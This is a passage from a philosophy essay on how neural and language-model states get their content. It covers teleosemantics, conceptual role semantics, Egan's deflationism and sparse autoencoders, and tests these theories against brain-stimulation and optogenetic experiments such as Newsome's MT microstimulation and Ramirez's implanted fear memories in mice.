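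Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to this kind of dependence. He argues that a language model's selection history is connected to the world only through human raters. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing. Language models, he says, are selected for linguistic adequacy, so the theory loses its power to explain them. His argument assumes that the selection process itself must involve contact with the thing represented, so it is not enough that the selectors have had such contact.

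That premise may be too strong, because it would also apply to much human learning. A child at school learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and her teacher's approval is the only feedback she gets. If the teacher had mistakenly taught her that it was Sydney, we would say she had a false belief about Australia, not a true representation of what her teacher believed. Cojocariu could answer that the child uses many of the same concepts to find her way around and get what she wants, so her thoughts about Australia are connected to abilities that succeed or fail regardless of anyone's approval. A model that has learned only from text and ratings has no such abilities.

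Garson and Papineau's treatment of dopamine suggests a more moderate view. Dopamine, not food, directly strengthens a rat's synapses, but they say a synapse can still have the function of getting food, because the system evolved to reinforce behaviour that leads to real rewards. They also say that a second process, which favours whatever releases dopamine, normally operates alongside this one. Both processes favour the same behaviour unless a drug releases dopamine without a real reward. Approval plays a similar part in fine-tuning. A model's state might have the function of tracking the truth because its developers designed the training to produce that, and also the function of tracking the judges' beliefs because the training in fact rewarded that. The two functions agree when the judges are right, but when the judges share a mistake, the same state can be false by the first standard and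 true by the second.

Other kinds of training depend less on human judgement. In a later essay on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that training robots on a combination of images, language and records of movement can favour states that help the robots act successfully. Merely attaching a camera or a robotic body to a language model would not have this effect, because the model's states would have no new history of selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that the contents of a network's states may not match human concepts. A state that training favoured because it helped with prediction, approval and movement together might track something in the world that people have no word for.

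## Content from present role, or from the explainer's purposes

Functional-role accounts base a state's content on its present causal role rather than its history of selection and training. To find out what an MT cell's firing represents, we would look at which judgements it supports, which other signals it competes with and which way it makes the eyes turn.

### Meaning as a role in thinking

The best-known account of this kind is conceptual role semantics, which philosophers developed for words and thoughts. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) identifies an expression's conceptual role with its causal role in reasoning and in linking the senses to behaviour. Suppose the brain contains sentences in an inner language, and one of them is FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means *if … then* if it has the right effects on a person's thinking. Someone who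 has this sentence and comes to think FELIX IS A CAT should tend to conclude FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. If she thinks FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, she should tend to conclude FELIX IS NOT A CAT. If she wonders whether Felix is an animal, she should tend to check whether he is a cat.

A thought's conceptual role includes only some of its effects. Block compares it to a herring's culinary role, which includes whatever affects human dining but not the amusement that herring may give to penguins. Block (1997) explains in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* that a thought's role also includes the effects it would have had in other circumstances.

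An MT cell takes no part in deductions, so we have to extend the theory to cover it. We might say that its firing supports the judgement that something is rising, counts against the judgement that something is falling, and turns the eyes upward.

### Roles that stop at the skin and roles that don't

Block's conceptual roles begin with sensory stimulation and end with bodily movement, and he accepts that such a role can't determine what a word refers to. In Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet is just like ours except that its seas and swimming pools contain a different substance, XYZ, instead of water. Block imagines that his trousers catch fire and he jumps into a pool, while his double on Twin Earth does the same. Block is thinking about water and his double about XYZ, but the same reasoning explains both jumps. He therefore divides meaning into two factors. One is the conceptual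 role, which he calls narrow meaning. The other connects the expression to things in the world, and he leaves it to a theory of reference or truth.

This division lets Block answer an objection from Fodor. Fodor said that if the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were a procedure for finding a sentence in a library book, the question would be about a sentence and not about Napoleon. Block replies that the internal role was never meant to determine what the question is about.

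Gilbert Harman thinks one factor is enough, provided that roles extend outside the body. In a paper quoted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he counts a concept's relations to things in the world, including past and future things, as part of its role. For example, the concept *red* is partly a matter of how we use it when we see red objects. Block calls these roles "long-armed" and the roles in his own theory "short-armed".

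Long-armed roles pose a problem when a familiar state has an unfamiliar cause. Suppose a traveller from Earth lands in a sea of XYZ and radios home that she is surrounded by water. If the role of her word "water" depends on what she is dealing with at the time, the word refers to XYZ and her message is true. Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false, so he says the relevant role is the one the word has in its normal context, which involves water.

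Harman also lets the meaning of my word "elm" depend on experts who can tell elms from beeches when I can't. Block objects that these additions serve the same purpose as a theory of reference. A long-armed role can be split into a short-armed role inside the body and a separate external factor, so the two positions may differ only in name.

### Cummins on functions

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part of a system can have a function without any history of selection. On his account, a part's function is whatever it can do that helps to explain some capacity of the whole system. Even making noise is a function of the heart if we are explaining how a patient's body lets a doctor detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope. A part therefore has a function only relative to the capacity that someone is analysing.

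Having a function of this kind is different from having a content, and Cummins did not think that a function plus a correlation was enough for content. He argues in his 1989 chapter *Interpretational Semantics* that the computational theory of cognition uses representation to explain how a system gets into states that covary with the world. Someone who accepts that explanation can't also say that representation consists in the covariation.

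### Intact and severed connections

Suppose an electrode makes an MT cell fire and the animal looks up, as it would for a rising object. On Block's account, the firing has its usual narrow content, because its place between the senses and behaviour hasn't changed. The current adds no new content, since it enters partway through the system and is not a sensory input. But narrow content alone doesn't make the firing false. For that, Block needs his external factor, which requires one of the theories of reference that the electrode case was supposed to test.

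On Harman's account, the firing resembles the traveller's message. In its normal context the cell responds to upward movement, so its firing here still represents upward movement and is false. This is plausible, but a normal context is hard to distinguish from the good conditions that theories based on a signal's typical trigger failed to specify.

If the electrode is removed and the fibres that carry the cell's output are cut, the cell still fires when something rises. On Neander's theory, the firing still means *upward movement*, and it is true. A theorist of short-armed roles has little reason to agree, because the firing no longer affects any judgement or movement. On Harman's account, the cell keeps its connection with moving objects but loses its part in thought and action. By Cummins's standard, the cell no longer has the function of contributing to the animal's capacity to follow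 what it sees.

If an experimenter cools the fibres to silence them for ten minutes, a role theorist can say that the firing keeps its role, as with the gland that a drug blocks for one night, because the firing would turn the eyes if the fibres were warm. But when the fibres have been cut, it is also true that the firing would turn the eyes if they were uncut. The theorist therefore has to say which imagined changes leave the system's present organisation intact. Cooling and cutting are easy to tell apart, but a connection that slowly weakens with disease doesn't clearly belong with either.

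### Malfunction and the normal role

Damage can also redirect a signal. Suppose that after a stroke, a cell that responds to upward movement makes the eyes turn down. The animal's present dispositions fit two descriptions equally well. On the one we would like to give, the cell signals the movement correctly and the rest of the brain mishandles the signal. On the other, the firing now means *downward movement*, so the signal is false and the eyes respond to it correctly.

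A defender can reply that content depends on a state's normal role, not its role after an injury. Block saw that roles could then be defined by either actual or ideal reasoning. On the first definition, a gambler's habit of expecting a win after a run of losses helps determine what he means by "likely". On the second, roles may have little to do with anyone's brain. Harman calculated that updating beliefs strictly by the rules of probability would require a billion conditional probabilities for thirty pieces of evidence. (Thirty items that can each be true or false have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations.) Block does not choose between the two definitions.

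The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* divides defenders of the theory into naturalists, such as Block and Harman, and normativists, such as Robert Brandom, for whom the role consists in the inferences a thinker ought to make. Norms suit a language because its speakers correct one another, but nobody corrects an MT cell. The cell's normal role can't simply be the one that most such cells have, because a malfunction can be common, as a widespread disease is. It might be the role that such cells were selected for, but then the theory depends on history and not only on present role.

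### If every connection counts

Block says the crucial question for his theory is when two conceptual roles are the same. Suppose you would infer DANGEROUS from TIGER and your neighbour would not. If every inference is part of a concept's role, the two of you have different concepts of a tiger, and you acquire a new one whenever you learn something about tigers. The change also spreads to other concepts, because their roles involve TIGER. On this view, a monkey that learned to press a lever when an MT cell fired would change the content of every signal in its brain.

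Some defenders accept holism, the view that meaning belongs to whole systems. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, holds that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. This view is consistent, but it makes content less useful to a scientist. If the contents of a monkey's signals change with every lesson, no generalisation about how the monkey responds to signals of upward movement can apply both before and after a lesson.

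One reply is to count only part of the role. Block points out that counting only the inferences that define a word leaves too little. If we keep the inference from "cat" to "animal" and drop the one from "cat" to "probably purrs", then "cat" means the same as "dog". With the monkey, we would like to count the link to the eyes and ignore the link to the lever. We can't justify this by saying that only the eye movements have to do with motion, because that assumes the content we are trying to explain.

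Block prefers to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, much as decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. On this view, the lever makes only a small difference. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody had a respectable measure of such similarity.

### Holism in a language model

Language models seem to supply one. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains that a model represents each word as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Words with similar meanings lie close together. Fodor and Lepore's objection applies again when we compare two models, because a pair of words may be close in one space and far apart in the other, and the spaces may not even have the same number of dimensions.

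Grindrod and his colleagues answer that we should compare a word's neighbours and ignore its position. Suppose the five nearest words to "trout" in one model are *salmon*, *carp*, *pike*, *river* and *angler*, and in another model *lake* replaces *angler*. The lists share four words, so the models treat "trout" in much the same way. Further training could alter every number in a model and leave most of these lists unchanged. On this view, a change of wiring would not have to change every content by much.

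Sparse autoencoders complicate the view that a word's meaning comes from its neighbours. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reproduce a language model's activations while using only a few of its own internal units at a time. Each unit corresponds to a feature, which researchers label by looking at the text that activates it. If "king" were simply a combination of features for *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*, its meaning would come from those features instead.

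Grindrod doubts that features are parts of meanings. His example is the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, where four features contribute noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", a third apparently to first-person text and a fourth to verbs about the body. The first carries nearly all of the word's meaning, so the features hardly break that meaning down.

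The list of features also depends on the autoencoder. A small one might have five features, for *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, so that a blue square activates two of them. Because training penalises each active unit, a larger autoencoder may instead learn six features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that a blue square activates only one. Similarly, an autoencoder with a feature for the name "Lily" may have a feature for women's names other than "Lily" instead of one for all women's names.

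This is the problem of holism in a new form. The language model is the same in both analyses, but its features have different neighbours. If a feature's content depends on its neighbours, it depends partly on the size of the autoencoder someone chose to train. Grindrod responds by putting features and words into a single network of similar meanings. He notes that this requires the features to be countable, although there are infinitely many directions between any two. He thinks our intuitions support this, since we don't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between one for Helen Keller and one for Jane Goodall. The intuition is less convincing for perception, since there is a third direction of movement halfway between two others.

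Comparing neighbours also works better for words than for cells. Two models can share a vocabulary, so we know which words to compare, but MT cells have no labels. Eight cells might prefer eight evenly spaced directions, with each behaving most like the cells on either side of it. Swapping every direction for its opposite would leave the pattern of similarities unchanged, so we can't use that pattern to work out which cell represents *upward*. We need to know how the cells are connected to the eyes or the muscles, and perhaps to things that move.

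### Egan's deflationary account

Frances Egan accepts that an investigator's purposes help to determine content, and does not think this is a defect. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (Egan, 2018) illustrates her view with an adding machine in which two physical states cause a third. One mapping groups these physical states into symbols, and another assigns numbers to the symbols, so that the third number is the sum of the other two. The physical states make the machine work, and we use the numbers to understand what it does.

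She treats the brain similarly. The vehicles, the computations, and the correlations between vehicles and the world are all real, and together they explain how an animal succeeds or fails. Everyday contents, such as *fly* or *edge*, belong to what she calls a gloss on the explanation. They help scientists follow the flow of information and connect a circuit with an ability we already know about, such as seeing. They can also stand in for a mechanism that nobody has yet described.

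A gloss has to fit the facts. Egan says we could interpret a system's states as share prices only if they tracked the market. But several glosses may fit equally well, and then the choice depends on what we want to explain. If we want to understand the frog's place in its environment, we might say its prey signal means *fly*. If we want to understand how its visual system works, *small dark moving thing* may be better. Once we choose *fly*, the signal misrepresents whenever it fires and there is no fly.

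Egan does not discuss electrodes, but her view has clear consequences for them. A scientist explaining why a monkey reports movement in a stationary scene will say that the stimulated cell still represents *upward movement*, and so misrepresents the scene. A scientist measuring how far a current spreads through the tissue does not need that content, and may describe the firing simply as a response to the current. The two scientists agree about what happened in the brain, and on Egan's view there is no further fact about content that either has missed. If the cell's output does not affect the monkey's judgement, the first scientist has no reason to include the cell in her explanation.

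William Bechtel objects that neuroscientists do care about content. He describes the years of research prompted by the discovery of place cells as an attempt to determine what the cells represent. Egan answers that the achievement was finding out which conditions make the cells fire and how their firing guides the animal, and that once this is known, saying a place cell represents a location adds nothing to the theory.

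### Egan against Shea

Shea disagrees with Egan but relies on many of the same facts. The frog's signal correlates with small dark things, but this explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that such things are usually nutritious. The signal's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the feeding directly, as Shea requires, so he takes the content to be *nutritious flying object*.

In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) replies that the signal correlates with flies, small dark things and nutritious objects, and that the frog exploits all three correlations equally. She argues that if we prefer the explanation that mentions nutrition because it is simpler, we let our own tastes decide what the frog represents. The contrast between mediated and unmediated, she writes, "does not pick out a difference in the world". Shea maintains that explanatory relations are objective, and that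 other sciences take this for granted.

Egan's criticism seems too strong. Size, colour and movement cause the frog's snap, while nutrition causes the benefit, whatever kind of explanation we prefer. So once we have decided which outcome to explain, the facts favour one correlation. Shea thinks the history of selection and learning determines which outcome that is, because getting food contributed directly to survival. Egan's better point is that Shea specifies the task as getting nutrients before he asks which explanation is most direct.

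They also disagree about whether content explains anything. Shea argues that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. His robot missed its power source because someone had changed its counter from 30 to 90. Egan would say that we can explain this without mentioning representation. The robot used the counter's value to work out how far to drive, and that value usually equals its position in centimetres, but this time it did not. Shea answers that anyone who accepts such an explanation has accepted everything he means by content, and is arguing only about the word. For Egan the disagreement is about more than the word, because the explanation mentions a correlation and its breakdown, and neither is a condition of accuracy.

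On Shea's theory, the counter was wrong even if no one tries to explain what the robot did. On Egan's, the counter didn't match the position, but the mismatch counts as an error only under an interpretation. People do the interpreting, and their purposes and interpretations have contents of their own. Egan avoids a circle by offering only an account of how cognitive scientists use the notion of representation, not a general theory of it. Her account therefore leaves open how a neuroscientist's own thoughts about movement come to be about movement.

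## Signals switched on by electrodes or light

The examples so far used an imaginary electrode, but neuroscientists have been stimulating real MT cells since about 1990 and have run similar experiments on touch, faces and memory. These experiments show what the rest of the brain does with an artificially caused signal, but they don't measure the signal's content directly. How much they tell us about content depends on which theory we accept and on whether the stimulation produced the usual signal.

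### Motion that was not on the screen

In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) trained monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. Each monkey kept its gaze on a fixed point while dots flickered in a circular patch elsewhere on the screen. Some dots moved together, and the rest appeared at random. The percentage that moved together, called the coherence, determined how hard the task was. After a second or two the dots vanished, and the monkey looked at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions it had seen. It got a drink if it was right.

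Two other findings suggest that monkeys rely on MT for this task. When the researchers destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT with a toxin, the monkey needed three to eight times as much coherence, but only on the side of the visual field that the damaged tissue served. Its ability to judge the orientation of stationary stripes did not change. Single MT cells were also about as sensitive as the whole animal. In one session, a simple rule for guessing the direction from one cell's firing was right 82% of the time at 4.4% coherence. The monkey needed 6.1% to do as well on the same trials.

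Neighbouring MT cells form columns that share a preferred direction, so a small current can excite many cells with the same preference. Newsome and colleagues chose sites where the preferred direction stayed constant for at least 150 micrometres along the electrode's path. They matched the dots to the place, direction and speed that the local cells preferred. On a random half of the trials they delivered 200 pulses a second at 10 microamps for as long as the dots were visible.

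At one site, the current changed the monkey's choices as much as an extra 7.7% of dots moving in the preferred direction would have, and at another, as much as an extra 20.1%. Suppose the cells at the second site preferred upward movement and 10% of the dots were moving down. With the current on, the monkey would report upward movement about as often as it would with 10.1% of the dots moving up and the current off. The researchers tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30. At 29 of those, it favoured the cells' preferred direction.

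The current seems to have affected the monkey's judgement of the dots, not just its eye movements. The bias followed the cells' preferred direction even though the eye movement that reported that direction differed from site to site. The effect shrank or disappeared when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells did not respond to. In one monkey, two sites only 250 micrometres apart, with opposite preferences, produced opposite biases.

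The monkeys had no reason to learn to follow the current as a separate cue. According to *Playing the electric light orchestra*, they got a drink only for answering correctly about the dots, whether or not the current was on. A monkey that let an odd sensation from the current guide its choice would have earned fewer drinks.

Stimulation can also help separate the properties that a cell's firing correlates with. Some MT cells respond most to movement in one direction at one depth. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* tested such cells with a picture of a transparent, rotating cylinder, made from one sheet of dots moving right and another moving left. Which way the cylinder seems to turn depends on which sheet looks nearer. An added signal for only *rightward* or only *near* should not favour either rotation, because both rotations include rightward movement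 and a near sheet. A signal for *rightward and near* should favour the rotation in which the rightward sheet is nearer. Stimulation did bias the monkeys' reports toward the rotation that matched the cells' combined preference.

Some neural signals correlate with a feature of the world without affecting the animal's behaviour. Cells in MST, an area next to MT, respond to the flow of the visual scene past a moving animal and also to signals from the inner ear about which way the animal is heading. Stimulating these cells changed monkeys' judgements of heading when the monkeys relied on visual flow, but not when they relied on the inner ear. The cells at the stimulated sites responded only weakly to the inner ear, so they may carry some inner-ear information that the monkey does not use. In Baker and colleagues' terms, they would represent this information at Level 1 but not at Level 3.

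### Touches that never reached the skin

Experiments on touch have used current to replace a natural signal, rather than only add to one as in the dot experiments. An object vibrating against a fingertip between 5 and 50 times a second causes a sensation called flutter, and some cells in the primary somatosensory cortex fire in time with it. Researchers trained monkeys to compare the frequencies of two successive vibrations, then replaced the second vibration with pulses of current in this part of the cortex. The monkeys could still report whether the second frequency was higher or lower than the first, although both changed from trial to trial, and their performance was indistinguishable from that with two real vibrations. To do this, a monkey has to compare an artificial signal with its memory of a natural one.

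The results were nearly the same when the vibrations and pulses were irregular, as long as their average frequencies matched. The exact timing of the pulses therefore seems to matter little for this task.

*Biological and bionic hands* reviews a related experiment on location, in which each trial normally consisted of pokes at two places on the skin. In some trials, an electrode replaced one of the pokes by stimulating cells that responded to the same place. The review also reports that when the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the surface of people's somatosensory cortex, they could say where on the body they felt the sensation, but usually described it as numbness, tingling or sometimes pain. An artificial signal may therefore produce a sensation in the right place but of the wrong kind, and an animal that reports only place or only kind could not reveal this mismatch.

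### Faces over objects

People can describe what they see in more detail than monkeys can. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, studied a patient who had strips of electrodes along the underside of his brain for clinical reasons. Recordings showed that several neighbouring electrodes lay over face-selective tissue in the fusiform face area, and that a nearby site responded most to colour. The researchers stimulated individual sites while the patient looked at various objects. Stimulating the face area made him see an illusory face, whatever he was looking at, and stimulating the colour sites produced illusory rainbows. In both cases he said that the object had not changed.

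Researchers can often tell from activity in the face area which non-face object a person is viewing. If the patient's brain had used that activity to see objects in general, disturbing it should have changed how the objects looked, but it did not. Schalk and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the brain uses everything a scientist can decode from it.

The patient's reports leave the signal's target unclear. Discover's *facephenes brain stimulation creates phantasmal faces* asks whether he saw the objects as having faces or saw separate faces laid over them, and finds his halting descriptions compatible with either. If he saw a box as having a face, the signal misrepresented the box, but if he saw a face in front of the box, it misrepresented that part of the scene and may have had nothing to do with the box. The signal's content could be *face* in both cases.

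Other patients have reported different effects. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, found that stimulation distorted a patient's perception of faces, but the patient did not report illusory ones. Murphey and Maunsell (2009), in *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, found that how likely people were to notice stimulation depended on the area's place in the visual hierarchy. When they stimulated the face area, people noticed either nothing or a simple spot of light. The illusory face is therefore good evidence about one patient, but it does not justify concluding that current in this area generally produces the signal that a face produces.

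### A fear learned with the help of light

Electrodes select cells by location, but optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light, lets researchers select cells by what they have responded to. *Inception of a false memory by optogenetic manipulation*, by Liu, Ramirez Moreno and Tonegawa, describes how researchers identified cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active while mice learned to fear a place. When the mice were in an unrelated place, reactivating these cells with light was enough to bring back the fear.

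Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, went further and tried to make mice fear a place where nothing bad had happened. They used mice in which active cells produce a light-sensitive protein, except while the mice are eating food that contains the drug doxycycline. The experiment had three stages:

1. A mouse that was off the drug explored box A, so the cells that were active there became sensitive to light.
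2. The next day, back on the drug, the mouse received shocks to its feet in a different box, B, while light reactivated the cells from box A.
3. Over the following two days, the researchers put the mouse in box A and in a new box, C, and measured how much it froze, which is how mice show fear.

The eight mice in the main group had never received a shock in box A, but after being shocked elsewhere they froze there far more than before. They did not freeze more than usual in box C. Six control mice, whose cells produced a fluorescent marker but not the light-sensitive protein, did not come to fear box A. In a second experiment, the mice visited both A and C before the shocks, but only the cells active in A were sensitive to light, and again the mice feared only A. When the researchers made the cells active in C light-sensitive instead, the mice feared C. Mice that received the shocks without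 the light did not come to fear A.

In a version with two connected chambers, the fear also led the mice to avoid the chamber whose cells the light had activated. When the researchers put mice from the second experiment in another box, the mice froze about 25% of the time with the light on, but no more than usual with it off.

These results do not by themselves show that the light made the mice think of box A. If the light set off cells that represented nothing, and the shocks linked those cells to fear, the mice would still freeze in box A later, because the box would set off many of the same cells. The results require only that the same vehicle occurred in box A and under the light. Ramirez and colleagues make the stronger proposal that the light made the mice retrieve their memory of box A, and that this memory became associated with the shocks.

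Their proposal is plausible, because cells that respond to a place usually help an animal remember it, but researchers can easily assume it without noticing. In *Engrams reconsidered*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects that research on engrams, the physical traces of memories, tends to confuse groups of cells with the information they carry. By one standard criterion, an engram's content stays the same from learning to recall, so anyone who calls the labelled cells an engram in this sense has already assumed that their content survived.

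If the light did make the mouse remember box A, the memory was not necessarily false, because the mouse had been in A the day before. The firing would be in error if the mouse's brain used it to track its current location, because the mouse was in B. The association between A and the shocks is a clearer error. By Garson and Papineau's reasoning, mice have an evolved mechanism for linking places with dangers, so the new connection has the function of matching a danger in A, but there was no danger in A.

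Light can also activate selected cells in the visual cortex. In 2019 James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues trained mice to tell apart stripes of two orientations and then used holograms to aim light at cells that preferred one orientation or the other. The mice responded to the light much as they did to the corresponding stripes. The light also caused activity in many cells it had not been aimed at, and these tended to have related preferences.

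### From equal treatment to equal content

In the successful experiments, later stages of the brain treated the artificial signal much as they treat a natural one. The two signals could still differ in content, just as a vending machine can accept a metal disc of the right size and weight as a coin even though the disc is not money. Whether they do differ depends on what gives neural signals their content.

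The experiments support Block's narrow content fairly directly, since a signal's effects on judgement and action are part of its role. But they test only a small part of that role. A monkey that can report only *up* or *down* cannot report that the dots looked odd, or that it saw no movement but felt inclined to answer "up". Nobody knows what the stimulated monkeys saw. The patient in the face experiment could say more, and he described a face.

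The dot experiment poses a problem for purely statistical theories that seemed artificial earlier. Newsome and colleagues turned the current on in half of the trials, and on that schedule the current shared more information with the cell's firing than upward movement did. On a purely statistical theory, the firing may therefore represent the current if we count only the trials in the session, but it represents upward movement if we count the monkey's whole life. The monkey kept responding as if the cells signalled movement, which is a reason to count the longer period. But a theorist who chooses the period for that reason is relying on how the brain uses the signal, not only on statistics.

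Neander and Millikan agree that the stimulated MT cells represent *upward movement*, because the cells had their functions before the electrode was introduced. This content depends on history, so the monkey's choices cannot confirm it. They do show that MT has consumers whose success depends on what is moving, as Millikan's theory requires. The error can also be a matter of degree, because some of the dots may really be moving up. Suppose 10% of them are, and the current has the same effect as another 20.1% moving up. The signal then represents the direction correctly, but if it also represents the strength of the movement, it represents it as about three times stronger than it is.

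When the dots were moving down and the current made the monkey answer "up", the monkey got no drink. Shea can point to these failures to argue that the cells represented upward movement, because their error would explain why the monkey failed on those trials and not on others. If the cells represented the current, they were correct every time and the failures need another explanation. Egan would accept the same pattern of success and failure but treat the content as a gloss. On her view, the current did have the same effect as 7.7% more moving dots, but saying that the monkey's brain represented more movement than there was is a convenient way of speaking.

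### Whether the usual signal occurred

All of these conclusions assume that the current produced a signal of the usual type. If the stimulated firing belongs to a different type, as a critic could argue, the experiments have not tested whether the usual signal keeps its content.

The electrical pulses make nearby cells fire together, many times a second, while a moving object makes them fire at times that vary from cell to cell. The current may also reach the wrong cells. Newsome and colleagues chose a strength that, in an earlier study, had directly excited cells only within about 85 micrometres of the electrode. But they could check the cells' preferences only along the electrode's path, and they thought the current had almost certainly reached other columns in some of their experiments. Activity can also spread further through the connections between cells. Finally, the electrode excites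 MT directly, whereas a moving object first excites the retina and a series of other visual areas.

Monkeys' behaviour also suggests a difference. They readily notice a strong current in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, but they reliably notice stimulation of later visual areas only after thousands of training trials. In another experiment, monkeys that learned to detect a very weak current in the primary visual cortex became worse at detecting real stimuli in the corresponding part of the visual field. Practising with real stimuli again restored that ability but made them worse at detecting the current. If the current and real stimuli produced the same signal, practice with one should have helped with the other.

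Some attempts to reproduce a natural effect fail. Raising the current in MT from 10 to 80 microamps removed the directional bias and made the monkeys worse at the task. Ramirez and colleagues repeated their procedure in another part of the hippocampus, CA1, and found no fear of box A. There, 30% of the active cells were common to boxes A and C, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. An earlier group had used a drug to reactivate labelled cells throughout the forebrain over a longer period. Without the drug, their mice didn't freeze more in either the original box or the box where they had been shocked. They showed the memory only in the shock box while the drug was reactivating the cells from the original one. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that such widespread activation creates a new, synthetic memory.

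Even if the critic is right, the monkey may still have misrepresented the dots. Even if a stone's splash has no content, a beaver that dives in response to it presumably has some internal signal of danger, and that signal is false. Similarly, the firing in MT might mean nothing while a later signal, which MT's output causes in the ordinary way, falsely represents upward movement. An error in that later signal would explain the monkey's choices as well as an error in MT would.

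The objection does not apply equally to every experiment. *Are spatial frequency cues used for whisker-based active discrimination?* argues that stimulating a rodent's whisker cortex is "far less artificial than appears at first glance". When a whisker touches something, cells typically fire once or in a short burst and then fall silent for some time, and the activity spreads widely across the cortex. A pulse of current has much the same effect. Electrodes can imitate a natural response more easily when it is brief and synchronised.

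Natural signals also vary. When Newsome and colleagues repeatedly showed a monkey equally coherent motion, the same MT cell fired a different number of times from trial to trial. If signals of the same type had to have exactly the same pattern, hardly any two natural signals would be of the same type. So the type has to allow some variation, and the critic has to explain why it excludes the variation an electrode introduces. A plausible test is whether the variation matters to the mechanisms that use the signal, and irregular timing didn't matter to them in the flutter experiment.

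### Millikan's reply

Millikan's rule for honeybee dances covers even a dance that no bee has used before. Under a similar rule for MT, a pattern of activity that only an electrode has ever produced could have content, if it falls within the rule's range.

Suppose MT has eight groups of cells, with preferred directions 45 degrees apart. Each group fires 30 times a second when nothing moves. Movement in direction θ changes the rate of a group that prefers direction θᵢ to

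30 + 20 cos(θ − θᵢ).

Rightward movement therefore raises the *right* group's rate to 50 spikes a second, lowers the *left* group's to 10 and leaves the *up* group's at 30. If an electrode adds 30 to the *up* group's rate while something moves right, that group fires 60 times a second, a rate no natural movement could cause.

One possible rule treats each group's firing as an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its rate, and adds the arrows. Rightward movement alone gives a total of 80 to the right. The electrode adds 30 upward, so the total points about 21 degrees above right. By this rule, the new pattern has definite but false content, since the movement is horizontal. The rule also explains why a strong current might fail, since the extra arrows cancel if it excites all eight groups equally.

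Another possible rule assigns a pattern the preferred direction of whichever group fires fastest. The two rules agree for movement in any of the eight directions, but they disagree about the new pattern, to which the second rule assigns *straight up*. If the animal's ancestors only needed to tell those eight directions apart, both rules fit every past success. Millikan can answer that the right rule is the one that explains how the consumers achieved those successes. The first rule applies if they combined the activity of all the groups, and the second applies if they found the most active group.

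The reply works best when the artificial pattern differs from natural ones only in ways that natural ones differ from each other, such as how much each group fires. It is less clear how the reply applies if the pattern differs in some new way. The bees' rule uses the length and direction of a dance, so it assigns no special content to a dance twice as fast as any bee has ever danced. The rule can ignore speed if it makes no difference to the other bees, but if they become too confused to follow the dance, it is arguably outside the rule's range. The same choice arises for MT cells that fire in unnatural synchrony, and a rule alone can't settle it.

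### Measurements that would help

The most direct test is to record from the areas that receive MT's output, both when something moves and when the current is on. Francis, Rozenboym and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for touch in *Similarities Between Somatosensory Cortical Responses Induced via Natural Touch and Microstimulation*. In macaques, they stimulated the thalamus, which relays signals from the body, and compared the cortex's responses with its responses to natural touch. For MT, the evoked activity should differ from the average response to upward movement by no more than natural responses do. One could also fit a decoder only to trials with natural movement and see whether it classifies the stimulated trials as upward movement.

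A monkey could report the direction on a dial instead of choosing between two lights. In the example with eight groups, a report of about 21 degrees above right would suggest that its brain adds the arrows, and a report of straight up would suggest that it picks the most active group. The earliest trials would be the most informative, because the monkey would have had no chance to learn how to respond to the unfamiliar signal.

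Researchers can also look for effects that the task does not require. Stimulating motion-selective cells makes monkeys more likely to choose the direction those cells prefer, and quicker to do so. If the current acts like extra motion, it should also make the monkeys more confident in that choice, by an amount researchers can predict from how often they choose that direction. A monkey that had only learned to associate an odd sensation with one of the lights would be unlikely to match natural performance in all these ways.

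Changing the timing of the pulses would help identify which features of the pattern matter. In people, older studies that reported complex images, such as faces and scenes, generally used about 50 pulses a second. More recent studies that reported only simple spots used 200. *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision* (2020) found that sighted and blind people could see forms when researchers stimulated electrodes in sequence. Timing evidently affects the mechanisms that identify shapes, though it made little difference to the monkeys comparing frequencies on their fingertips. The same burst of artificial firing could therefore count as the usual signal for one consumer and an unfamiliar one for another.

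## Signals whose input or body has changed

An electrode disturbs a brain for a few seconds and leaves its connections mostly unchanged. When an animal loses a limb or a surgeon reroutes one of its nerves, the change can last for life, and the rest of the brain has time to adapt. A signal might keep its old content and be false from then on, or it might acquire new content that is usually true.

In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë (2003) distinguish two possible outcomes when part of the cortex receives input from a new source. For example, the part that normally responds to touches on the arm may lose its input and start to respond to touches on the face. The cortex "dominates" the new source if its activity still feels like a touch on the arm, and "defers" to it if the activity comes to feel like a touch on the face.

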